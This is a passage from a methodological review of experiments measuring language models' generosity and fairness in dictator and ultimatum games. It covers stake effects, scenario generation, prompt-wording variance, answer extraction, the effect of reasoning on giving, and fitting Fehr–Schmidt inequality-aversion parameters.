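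A cleaner design would separately vary whose money is split and whether the model is asked what should be proposed or what it would propose. The four prompts would ask what I should propose, what you would propose in my place, what you should propose with your own money, and what you do propose. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses a similar design for the decision whether to report a wrongdoer. The researchers kept the story fixed and asked models whether reporting is right, whether people do it, and whether the model itself would.

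Schmidt and colleagues' results, now dated, suggest that a model's advice can also be more generous than its own play. They tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, with prompts in which a player asks how to divide 10 euros, and collected nearly 600,000 valid answers. The model advised dictators to give 6.44 euros on average and ultimatum proposers to offer 4.13. People usually do the reverse and offer more when the other side can refuse. The same model had shared about as much as people do when it played the dictator game for itself, with tokens as the stake. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the result is the opposite of Llama 3.3 70B's.

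The authors also gave the model the kind of comprehension questions that human participants answer before a game. It got the dictator questions right every time. When they asked what the proposer has after the responder rejects an offer of 2 euros, it always answered 10 euros instead of nothing. Overlooking the veto would explain why the advice didn't go up, but not why it went down by more than 2 euros.

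A further test separated dislike of inequality from punishment. The user simply chose between getting 1 euro while someone else got 9, and both getting nothing. The model almost never recommended the second option. When the first option instead gave the user 10 euros and the other person none, the model recommended the second in more than 35 per cent of cases. Taken at face value, the model was more willing to destroy money when the inequality favoured its own user.

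Schmidt and colleagues compared all this advice with choices people made for themselves. They concede that people may recommend more generosity than they practise. A like-for-like benchmark would use advice from human participants.

### How much money to put on the table

Researchers can change the stake at no cost when the money is imaginary. Some prompts describe the money as real. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, uses prompts that describe the stake as 100 tokens "which have real monetary value", a claim the model cannot verify.

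Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally move towards the self-interested prediction as stakes rise. In their data, four of the six models did so, GPT-5 mini hardly changed, and Gemma went the other way. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its share steadily as the stake grew. People tend to offer a smaller share of very large sums, but there is no such rule for language models.

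The average effect of the stake can be misleading even within one model. Gemma's share rose on average by 5.7 points for every tenfold increase in the stake, but the detailed regression shows a fall of 15 points when Gemma played for itself against an AI and a rise of 29 when it advised a person against an AI. When DeepSeek's model played for itself, it offered a person half at every stake, and its whole decline came from games between two AIs.

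Reporting offers as percentages can also create an apparent stake effect when a model offers the same sum at every stake. When Llama 3.3 70B advised a person playing against an AI, its fitted offer started at 7.41 per cent and fell by 3.09 points for every tenfold rise in the stake. A constant offer of $1 produces exactly those coefficients, since $1 is 10 per cent of $10, 1 per cent of $100, 0.1 per cent of $1,000 and 0.01 per cent of $10,000. The model had apparently followed the textbook advice to offer the smallest positive amount, and took that to be one dollar. Reporting offers in dollars as well as percentages would have made the constant offer obvious.

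The stake can change without altering anything else in the game if every payoff changes in proportion. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does this in the prisoner's dilemma by multiplying all payoffs by the same constant, which keeps their order the same. When the game is to split money, the smallest unit should change in proportion too, so a model that can offer whole dollars out of $10 should be limited to multiples of $1,000 out of $10,000.

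Prompts also usually omit how much money the player already has. Polachek and colleagues stated in half of their prompts that the player already had 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share in response to those prompts, though for some the difference was very small. A selfish player would ignore money it keeps whatever happens, and a generous one might be expected to give more when richer.

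### Estimating the money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much the models' proposals cost the proposer. If a responder accepts any offer of at least t per cent of the stake and refuses anything lower, the proposer can keep at most 100 − t per cent. A proposer who offers x per cent, where x is at least t, keeps 100 − x and gives up (x − t)/(100 − t) of that maximum. A proposer who offers less than t loses all of it.

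For human responders, the authors assumed that t was 25 per cent. For AI responders, they used the average minimum that the same model had given for that stake and pairing. On these assumptions, models playing for themselves against an AI lost between 8 per cent (GPT-5 mini) and 96 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the possible payoff. Models advising a person against an AI lost between 45 per cent (Mistral) and 100 per cent (DeepSeek). They conclude that the models do not maximise earnings and generally lose more against people.

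This measure does not distinguish excessive generosity from excessive greed. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5 mini both lost by offering too little. DeepSeek's model lost everything as an adviser because it recommended offering an AI 10 per cent, while its own minimum in the AI's position averaged about 20 per cent. GPT-5 mini offered people more than it offered AIs, but its estimated loss rose from 8 per cent against an AI to 60 per cent against a person. Its offers to people averaged around 18 per cent, and most fell below the assumed threshold.

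The calculated loss also depends heavily on the lowest offer people are assumed to accept. A proposer who offers 20 per cent loses everything if people refuse anything below 25 per cent, and loses nothing if they refuse only offers below 20. In reality, some people would accept 20 per cent and others wouldn't. An equal split forgoes (50 − 25)/75, or a third, of the possible payoff if there is a sharp cut-off at 25 per cent, but only about 7 per cent of the best expected earnings if the chance of acceptance rises gradually, as in the previous section's example.

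The assumption about AI responders is no safer. The prompt described the other side only as an artificial intelligence model, with nothing to suggest that it was a copy of the proposer. One result also looks like an error. Llama 3.3 70B's minimum as an AI responder facing a human proposer has the same coefficients as its advised offer, 7.41 and −3.09, which means $1 in both cases. An offer that exactly meets the minimum forgoes nothing, but the paper reports a loss of 50 per cent. Rounding might have put the offer slightly below the average minimum at two of the four stakes, so that those two offers counted as total losses.

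The broader conclusion still holds for the most generous offers. Llama 3.3 70B gave another AI nearly everything, which isn't profitable under any reasonable assumption about the responder. For the models that made low or even offers, the size of the loss depends more on the threshold than on the model.

### Bare games and everyday stories

All of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts contain only a sum of money, another party and a rule. Such bare prompts keep the payoffs clear, but a model can easily recognise the game. An everyday story, such as two colleagues dividing a bonus, is harder to recognise and closer to what users ask about. It also brings in friendship, need, past favours and effort, any of which can justify an unequal split.

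To find out how a story affects a model's choices, a researcher has to present the same payoffs with different stories. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes such a design but does not run it. Each game would appear as a bare table of payoffs and as a neutral, a cooperative and a competitive story, with further versions that assign roles or use arbitrary labels for the choices. Every version must contain enough information to reconstruct the payoffs exactly. If a model then gives half in the bare game and a fifth in the competitive story, it has responded to the story, because nothing else has changed.

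### Producing scenarios in bulk

Writing hundreds of stories by hand is slow, so researchers have paid people to write them or had a language model do it. In an early but flawed attempt, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) collected scenarios for several games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. In their dictator game, the dictator chose between a generous split that clearly favoured the recipient, an equal one and a stingy one. Writers filled in a separate field for each feature that defines the game, such as why the recipient has to accept and why the two parties will not meet again.

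In everyday scenarios, the authors struggled to find believable reasons for the proposer to lose his share when the responder refuses, so they let him keep it. That turned the ultimatum game into the impunity game, so a model's refusals there can't be compared with those from a true ultimatum game.

Paid writers produced 118 scenarios for the two money-splitting games, of which the authors kept 101, many after heavy editing. They also generated 400 with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Three contractors checked each of these against a list of questions, and 115 survived, or 29 per cent. In 48 per cent of the generated scenarios, the proposer had no authority to divide the item, for example because he didn't own it. In 44 per cent no option favoured the proposer, and 40 per cent did not involve splitting anything. (Some scenarios had more than one fault.)

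Each of these faults would distort what the answers show about a model's morals. If the proposer doesn't own the money, refusing to hand it out may be honest rather than stingy. If none of the options favours the proposer, even a selfish model will look fair.

The checkers also missed many faults. When the authors re-examined a sample of 20 scenarios per game, they put the rate of wrongly accepted scenarios at 28 per cent for money splits and 85 per cent for the prisoner's dilemma. At 28 per cent, about 32 of the 115 accepted splits would be defective. But the sample was small, and another of their checks, on dictator scenarios, gave a rate of only 7 per cent.

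A scenario can also pass every check and still reveal the expected answer. In one example that the authors considered a particularly good fit for the dictator game, Charles is rich and explicitly wants to share his wealth to help Jeremy, an old friend in financial trouble. A model's generous recommendation may then reflect only reading comprehension. Their friendship also suggests that they will meet again, so Charles might gain from being generous now.

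These faults call for caution in interpreting the models' answers. Among the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones recommended equal splits more often than smaller ones. Versions without that training showed no such trend. This gives some support to Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that training makes models generous. However, the answers were the same whether the scenario described a single meeting or an endless series, although generosity can benefit the giver only in a series. In 15 of 36 open-ended conversations about the scenarios, the model suggested options that weren't on the list, often a talk or a negotiation between the parties.

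Scenario generation has improved since then. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each based on a game in which two players have two choices each. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,816 candidates and graded each for realism and for whether it matched the intended game. The researchers kept the 84.5 per cent that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 29 per cent, because the games and judges were different, and a model that grades its own stories may miss the faults it tends to produce.

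Two further checks did not depend on the model's judgement. A program confirmed that 99.7 per cent of the scenarios had payoffs in the right order for their game, and two people who classified 30 scenarios from the text alone agreed on 26. A similar program could confirm that the two shares in a money split add up to the stake and that at least one option favours the proposer. A person would still have to read the stories, because the program could not detect that the money belongs to somebody else.

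## Collecting answers and varying the wording

A researcher sends the finished prompt to a model many times and turns the replies into numbers. Researchers usually fix the model version and settings first, then start every run in an empty conversation, repeat the question, vary its wording, extract the amount from each reply, and log any reply without a usable amount. A careless choice at any step can shift the average gift or make it look more precise than it is.

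### Fixing the model and its settings

A result for "Gemini" with no version number is close to useless, because such names cover many versions, which can behave very differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. In cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-5 mini only 6.3 per cent. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3.

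A model may behave differently a month later even under the same exact version name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a test in which models named sums in euros for founders with different names and backgrounds, first on 14 September 2026 and again on 18 October. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap in favour of founders with an elite background widened by about €34,000. Four other models showed no significant change in that gap. Researchers should therefore record the date of every run as well as the version.

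The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a hundred repeats add almost no information. Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, so the tests in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had to use Anthropic's default.

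Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which providers call reasoning or thinking. Users can't always turn this off. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) surveyed four Claude models in October 2026, with thinking disabled for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 had to be run with thinking on, at low effort. If Opus answers differently from Sonnet in such a comparison, thinking may be the reason.

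The same researchers sent every question as a single message with no earlier conversation. Otherwise, a model that gave $50 in an earlier answer may repeat the figure to stay consistent.

### Ten wordings of one question

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) designed a dictator-game study, which they call LLM-ABS ("LLM agent behavior study"), to address the effect of wording on models' answers. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction to divide a sum with another participant, all by hand. Eight models from eight companies answered each version ten times at a temperature of 1.0, giving up to 100 answers per model in each condition. Most of the models were small or ageing, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

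The researchers then varied three other features of the prompt, with eight variants of each:

- The system prompts were an empty one, three very short ones and four long ones taken from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.
- The amounts ranged from low to high and included numbers with 10 and 20 decimal places.
- The units included several currencies, different ways of writing the same currency, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

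They varied one feature at a time and held the others fixed, with "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt, a stake of 10 and the dollar sign. This keeps the comparisons simple but can't show how the features combine, for instance whether a long system prompt has the same effect when the stake is large.

Most models centred on an even split whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they departed from it, they tended to give more than half, but Qwen's model leaned more towards keeping the money. The Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave most of it away. The DeepSeek and Claude models hardly moved from 50/50 in most conditions, while Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic.

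Short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt led the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models to give more, and Grok's long prompt did the same to Gemini, GPT and Llama. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it also lists among the models that did not significantly change their splits across system prompts. Claude's long prompt had no significant effect, so length alone can't be the cause. A test with an empty system prompt may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves inside a product.

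The oddest result is that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin". Ten bitcoins are worth the same under either name, so no moral consideration could justify the difference. Comparisons between other units are harder to interpret, because 10 dollars, 10 bitcoins and 10 litres of water differ in value as well as in name.

All these variants were meant to be neutral, but researchers can also tell the model how to play, as Horton did with GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues inserted the single word "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker". *IDEEA* (2026) compares two strengths of such instructions for the dictator game. For example, the weak version tells the model to imagine being an equality-minded person, while the strong one tells it to prioritize minimizing the payoff gap. The paper treats the strong version's results only as an upper bound because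 that version leaks the evaluation criteria.

Studies of related games disagree about how much wording matters. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested seven models on two social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Four wordings of each game produced large shifts that the researchers could not have predicted. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75 per cent of the money. The choice of model made more difference in that game than the type of prompt. Both results fit Einwiller and colleagues' finding that some models were steady and others were not, and a researcher can't know in advance which kind a new model will be.

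### Why 100 answers are not 100 participants

Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether its wording affects the answers. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a task in which models ranked genes. Each prompt gave very stable results from run to run, yet two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different rankings. A researcher who had used only one of them would have wrongly assumed that the result was reliable because it was stable.

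People who play the game in a laboratory have different histories, so their average gives some evidence about how other people would play. But a hundred replies from one model to one prompt are all draws from a single probability distribution. Their average shows how the model tends to answer that prompt, and more draws only make that estimate more precise.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants could share up to 30 cents with a person described in one of two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nothing in every run with one description and 15 cents in every run with the other. Because Claude's answers never varied within a condition, the repeated runs effectively gave one answer per description, and the paper reports no significance test for Claude.

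Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers, ten from each of ten wordings, and the gifts have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. The standard error measures how far the average gift is likely to be from the average that unlimited data would give.

- If all 100 answers are independent, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2 points.
- If the model always gives the same answer to the same wording, all the variation lies between wordings. The researcher then has only ten separate pieces of information, and the standard error is 20/√10 = 6.3 points.

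Most cases fall between the two. If ρ is the fraction of the variance that lies between wordings, the standard error is 20 × √((1 + 9ρ)/100), where 9 is the number of repeats per wording minus one.

| Fraction of variance between wordings | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 10 |

The difference can change the conclusion. If the average gift is 44 per cent and the standard error is 2, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 48, so the model seems to give less than half. With a standard error of 6.3 and only ten wordings, the interval runs from about 30 to 58, so an even split is quite possible.

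If all the variation lies between wordings, repeating the same wordings doesn't reduce the standard error. It stays at 6.3 with 1,000 answers to the same ten wordings, but falls to 2 with a single answer to each of 100 wordings. It is usually better to spend the money on new wordings, repeating each a few times to measure how much of the variation is due to chance.

The researcher can cluster the standard errors, which means treating answers that share a wording as related. *Auditing a Moving Target* clusters by the 36 founder names in its prompts. Clustering still assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of all reasonable ones. Ten sentences written by one team are probably more alike than the prompts of ten strangers, so even the larger standard error that clustering gives may be too small. Rewordings like these also leave the dictator game easy to recognise, and disguising it is a separate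 test.

### Numbers, forms and free text

In the simplest format, the model answers with only a number. Zhang and colleagues told the model to output "ONLY an integer x" and defined x as the amount given to the other player. Such answers are easy to read. In the October 2026 survey of Claude models, where each answer was a digit from 1 to 6, researchers sent 9,600 requests per model for each version of the scenario, and only two of the runs had a missing answer, one each. But the model can't show its reasoning in this format, and readers can't see mistakes such as confusing the amount kept with the amount given.

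A looser format lets the model write freely as long as it marks its answer. In the dictator-game prompt from *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the model has to make one concrete choice and put the amount for the other player in square brackets. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) listed every whole-dollar gift from zero to the full stake and told the model to pick one.

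Researchers can find a responder's minimum acceptable offer by asking for it directly or by presenting offers one at a time for the model to accept or reject. Tak and colleagues used the second method, testing every whole-dollar offer below half the stake for stakes from $5 to $15. This method takes many more requests, but it can reveal inconsistencies that a single stated minimum would not show, such as a responder that accepts $2 and then rejects $3.

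Structured output makes the model fill in labelled fields, usually in JSON, which software can read directly. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had a model return either "SHARE" or "TAKE" in one field. If the reply was malformed, his program sent a correction and tried again, up to three times. All 281 recorded decisions were well formed. The fields need clear labels, because a label can confuse the model, as "distribute" did in Araujo and Uhlig's form. Researchers should also log retries, because the model then answers after seeing a correction instead of in a fresh conversation.

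Free text is closest to how people use chatbots and preserves the model's explanation, but researchers then have to extract the answer from it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning in six games. They chose plain text because some of their models didn't support structured output, and imposing a format on only the others could have biased the comparison. They used a program to identify replies that consisted only of an option's name, and GPT-4o to interpret the more complex ones.

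Einwiller and colleagues also collected free text, then made a second request asking the same model to convert its reply into an amount kept, an amount given or a refusal. This kept the procedure simple but makes the models harder to compare. Mixtral's answers may look erratic partly because Mixtral extracts the amounts incorrectly. Swapping the two players' shares, for example, turns a gift of 70 per cent into one of 30 but leaves an even split unchanged, so such errors would show up only in models that depart from 50/50. It would be safer to use one model to convert the replies of all eight and have a person check a sample of the results.

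### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies contain no amount. The model may refuse to play, which is itself a response to the moral question. The connection may also fail, or the reply may hit the length limit before it reaches a number. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* counts refusals and connection errors separately from unreadable answers. On Anthropic's service, reasoning counts towards the length limit, so a reasoning model may reach the limit before it gives an answer. Raising the limit can recover these truncated answers.

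Einwiller and colleagues filtered out both refusals and invalid answers, so their averages cover only the remaining replies. This is harmless if the discarded answers resemble the rest, but otherwise it can bias the averages. Suppose a model gives away half the money in 70 runs and 20 per cent in the other 30. Its true average is 41 per cent. If the software can't read half of the low gifts because they come with long justifications, the remaining 85 answers average 44.7 per cent, which overstates the model's generosity.

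A researcher can calculate how far missing answers could shift the average. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are missing and the other 80 average 50 per cent. If all the missing gifts had been zero, the full average would be 40 per cent, and if they had all been 100 per cent, it would be 60. The width of this range in points always equals the percentage of answers missing. If a fifth of the answers are missing, a researcher can't confidently rank two models whose averages differ by 5 points, unless there is good reason to think the missing answers were typical.

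### What reasoning does to giving

Li and Shirado tested five pairs of models 100 times per game. Each pair had one model with reasoning and one without. The stake was 100 points, and the model played the responder in the ultimatum game. The table gives averages as percentages of the stake.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given, without | Share given, with | Minimum acceptable offer, without | Minimum acceptable offer, with |
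|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 | 29.7 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41.0 | 32.1 | 20.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 50.0 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 21.2 |

Giving fell in all five pairs. The minimum acceptable offer rose in two pairs and fell in three, so reasoning had no consistent effect on the models' willingness to refuse a low offer.

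The averages don't show how differently two of the models behaved from run to run. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 runs. If it gave half in the other 84, the average would be 42.0 and the standard deviation 18.3, exactly the figures Li and Shirado report. So o1 seems to have usually split the points evenly, occasionally kept everything, and never given anything close to 42. DeepSeek-R1, with an average of 27.6 and a standard deviation of only 4.2, gave moderately less than half nearly every time.

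The Claude and Qwen pairs are the best evidence that reasoning is responsible, because each compares one model with reasoning on and off. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that may differ in other ways. Li and Shirado also varied the reasoning of a single model in a public goods game, where four players could each put 100 points into a pot that was doubled and shared equally. Each player got back only 50 of the 100 points they put in, but everyone gained if all contributed. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of runs when it answered in one step and in 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps first.

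The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because each game had only one wording. The 100 runs don't show whether the drop would persist with different wording. Qwen's 40-point fall probably would, but o1's fall of less than 8 points might not. The prompt also said that preferable strategies and future interaction were uncertain, which encourages strategic thinking and leaves open a second meeting where generosity might be rewarded.

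Li and Shirado compare the result to a theory, which psychologists still dispute, that people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection. A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recall the textbook solution. Both explanations predict smaller gifts, so they are hard to tell apart for now.

Newer studies suggest that reasoning doesn't always make models less cooperative. In Affonso's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 per cent, a negligible difference. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a game with repeated rounds. On average, they cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with exploitative ones. They seem to reward cooperation, but researchers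 can't observe this in a dictator game because the recipient makes no choices.

Reasoning can also change allocations in which the model has nothing to gain. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested seven families of models on a choice between two patients, with thinking on and off. Models left the choice to chance in 88.0 per cent of cases with thinking and 81.5 per cent without. Two families accounted for most of the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, favoured one particular patient in 32.8 per cent of cases without thinking and 1.7 per cent with it.

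There seem to be no published dictator or ultimatum results on giving for models released in the second half of 2026. Glass used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in his dictator game, but only as referees that applied other players' written strategies. Claude Opus 4.8 is among the newest models with ultimatum results, which come from a follow-up test in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025). When the prompt assigned it a selfless outlook, which called for keeping at most 30 per cent, the model sometimes offered the whole stake. The test had ten runs per condition and assigned the proposer its values, so it is weak evidence of how much Opus 4.8 would give by default.

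## Estimating fairness preferences from the splits

A researcher with a few hundred splits can average them or fit a formula that includes a penalty for inequality. Averages are easy to read, but they don't show how much money a model would give up to make a split more equal. If its assumptions hold, a formula can estimate that amount and predict choices in other games.

### Three simple scores

The most common score is the mean share given. It can hide a mix of equal splits and runs in which the model gives nothing, as it did for o1. A model that gives 40 per cent every time has the same mean as one that gives half in 80 runs out of 100 and nothing in the other 20.

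The share of equal splits separates these two models, since it is 0 per cent for the steady giver and 80 per cent for the one that switches. But a model that always keeps everything also scores 0 per cent. Counting any gift from 45 to 55 per cent as equal does not solve this, because a model that always gives 44 per cent would still score 0.

The offers a responder sees limit how precisely its minimum acceptable offer can be estimated. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ultimatum game with stakes from 2 to 10 and whole-number offers, repeated 100 times for each configuration. At a stake of 10, a responder who rejects 1 and accepts 2 has a minimum between 10 and 20 per cent of the stake. At a stake of 2, the only offer between nothing and everything is half, so the answers can't distinguish a minimum of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent.

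A histogram of the answers avoids most of these problems. The main advantage of a formula is that it puts a dictator's gift and a responder's refusal on a common scale, which a histogram doesn't do.

### A price on inequality

The formula that researchers use most comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. It gives each split a number, which economists call utility, and assumes that a player chooses the split with the highest number. For a player who gets x dollars while the other player gets y,

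U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The player's utility starts at his own payoff. If he has less than the other player, he loses α for every dollar of the difference. If he has more, he loses β for every dollar of the difference. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a player who gets $70 while the other gets $30 has a utility of 70 − 0.25 × 40 = 60. If he gets the $30 instead, his utility is 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. A player who cares only about money has α = β = 0.

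Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also keep β between 0 and 1, excluding 1 because a player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shorten his lead by a dollar, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

### What a dictator's gift reveals

Suppose a dictator with $100 gives g dollars, where g is at most 50. He keeps 100 − g and leads by 100 − 2g, so his utility is

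U = 100 − g − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Up to $50, each dollar he gives costs him a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it changes his utility by 2β − 1. He therefore gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if β is below 1/2. He never gives more than half, because each dollar past $50 costs him a dollar and puts him two more dollars behind, which lowers his utility by 1 + 2α.

The gift therefore shows only whether β is above or below 1/2. A model that always gives half could have a β of 0.51 or 0.95.

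### From a refusal to alpha

A responder who rejects an offer has a utility of zero. If she accepts a share s below half, the proposer leads her by 1 − 2s, and her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). She accepts when this is at least zero, which means that her minimum acceptable share is

s = α/(1 + 2α)

Solving for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s), so a researcher can convert a minimum into a parameter.

| Minimum acceptable share (%) | Implied α |
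|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 45 | 4.5 |
| 46.7 | 7.1 |
| 49 | 24.5 |

Araujo and Uhlig assumed a minimum of 25 per cent for people, and Mistral 7B's minimums in their study averaged 46.7 per cent. The table implies an α of 0.5 for people and about 7 for Mistral 7B, but these values illustrate the formula and are not estimates. The Mistral figure averages over several stakes and opponents, and the α implied by an average minimum differs from the average of the separate αs. For example, a model that demands at least 10 per cent in half its runs and at least 40 per cent in the rest has an average minimum of 25 per cent, which implies an α of 0.5, but the separate minimums imply αs of 0.125 and 2, which average slightly more than 1.

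Small differences in the minimum also change α much more when the minimum is close to half. Raising it from 20 to 24 per cent moves α from 0.33 to 0.46, while raising it from 45 to 49 per cent moves α from 4.5 to 24.5. No finite α fits a responder whose minimum is exactly half. Readers who see only α could mistake a difference of a few percentage points for a large moral disagreement, so researchers should report the minimums as well.

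The formula also treats every refusal as dislike of being behind, even one meant to punish the proposer. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, pooled estimates from 26 articles on human participants. The average α was 0.54 in games where another player's actions affected the result and 0.20 in choices one person made alone. They take the difference as a sign that α in such games reflects a response to others' behavior as well as concern about the gap.

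Ultimatum offers are a poor guide to β. A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half, but one with β below 1/2 offers the least he thinks the responder will accept. If he knows the responder's minimum is 30 per cent, he offers 30 per cent whether his β is 0 or 0.4. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* nevertheless uses the average ultimatum offer to estimate β.

### Gifts the formula cannot explain

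People give about 28 per cent on average in dictator games. The formula can produce that average if 56 people in 100 give half and the rest give nothing. But it can't explain why a single player would give 28 per cent every time. His β would have to be exactly 1/2, and then he would have no reason to prefer giving $28 out of $100 to giving $5 or $45. DeepSeek-R1's steady gifts in Li and Shirado's tests came close to this pattern.

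Fehr and Schmidt used linear functions to keep their model simple, but they acknowledged that some dictators' choices suggested a nonlinear dislike of being ahead. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) calls a linear value of money inconvenient because it limits predicted gifts to nothing or half.

One way to add curvature is to penalise the square of the lead. If the stake is 1 and the dictator leads by d, he keeps (1 + d)/2, and his utility becomes (1 + d)/2 − kd². This is highest when d = 1/(4k). With k = 0.57, he prefers a lead of 0.44, so he keeps 72 per cent and gives 28. A researcher can fit any gift between nothing and half by choosing k, so one observed gift can't test the formula.

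The formula also rules out a dictator who gives away more than half, as several models in Einwiller and colleagues' study often did. He would need an α below −1/2, meaning that he enjoyed being behind. Even then, the linear formula predicts that he gives everything away, so it can't explain a steady gift of 60 or 70 per cent.

### Allowing for random choices

Economists often add randomness instead of curvature. A random-utility model adds a random amount to each option's utility, and the player picks the option with the highest total. With a common distribution for these amounts, the probability of each gift is proportional to exp(U/λ), where λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is close to zero, the player almost always picks the best option. As λ grows, the choices approach a uniform draw.

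Suppose a dictator has β = 0.6 and α = 0.5, treats the stake as 1, and can give any multiple of 10 per cent. His best choice is to give half. With λ = 0.02, he gives half 63 per cent of the time and gives 44 per cent on average. With λ = 0.1, he gives half only 25 per cent of the time, and his average falls to 32 per cent. His preferences are the same in both cases, so a low average gift can reflect noise as well as selfishness.

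Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the observed gifts most probable. For ordinary dictator gifts, these values aren't unique. The probabilities depend only on (2β − 1)/λ for gifts below half and (1 + 2α)/λ for gifts above half, so the data can determine these two ratios but not all three parameters. For example, a player with β = 0.7, α = 1.5 and λ = 0.2 gives each amount with the same probability as the player with β = 0.6, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, so more runs of the same game can't distinguish them.

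A researcher could measure λ separately with a control task like Johnson and Obradovich's, if the noise is the same in both tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes a newer approach that estimates preferences and decision errors together. It uses three games and puts one weight on the absolute gap between payoffs. The weight can be negative for a player who seeks inequality, but a single weight can't distinguish dislike of being behind from dislike of being ahead.

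### Ten open-weight models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a random utility model to estimate Fehr–Schmidt parameters for language models. They tested ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run them. Eight had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Meta's much larger Llama 4 models. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because results from those are harder to reproduce.

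In their dictator game, unlike the usual one, Player B may reject the offer, but Player A then keeps the whole pot, so a selfish Player A still offers nothing. As a check, they ran a "pie game" in which Player A divides the pot into two portions and Player B picks one. An even split is the best selfish choice in this game, because Player B would take the larger portion.

In the pie game, the eight smaller models generally split the pot close to evenly. Gemma 3 did too, but it offered nothing in the dictator game, so its offers changed with the incentives. AllenAI's OLMo 2 offered about half in both games. That might reflect a preference for equality, but a model that ignored the rules would have given the same answers.

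The researchers worded the dictator game in three ways. The first-person prompt described a pot to divide "between us". The Player A prompt described two players and assigned the model the role of Player A. The adviser prompt instructed the model to help Player A. The researchers also varied the pot size, which made little difference, and sometimes asked for a rationale. Each model gave 120 answers.

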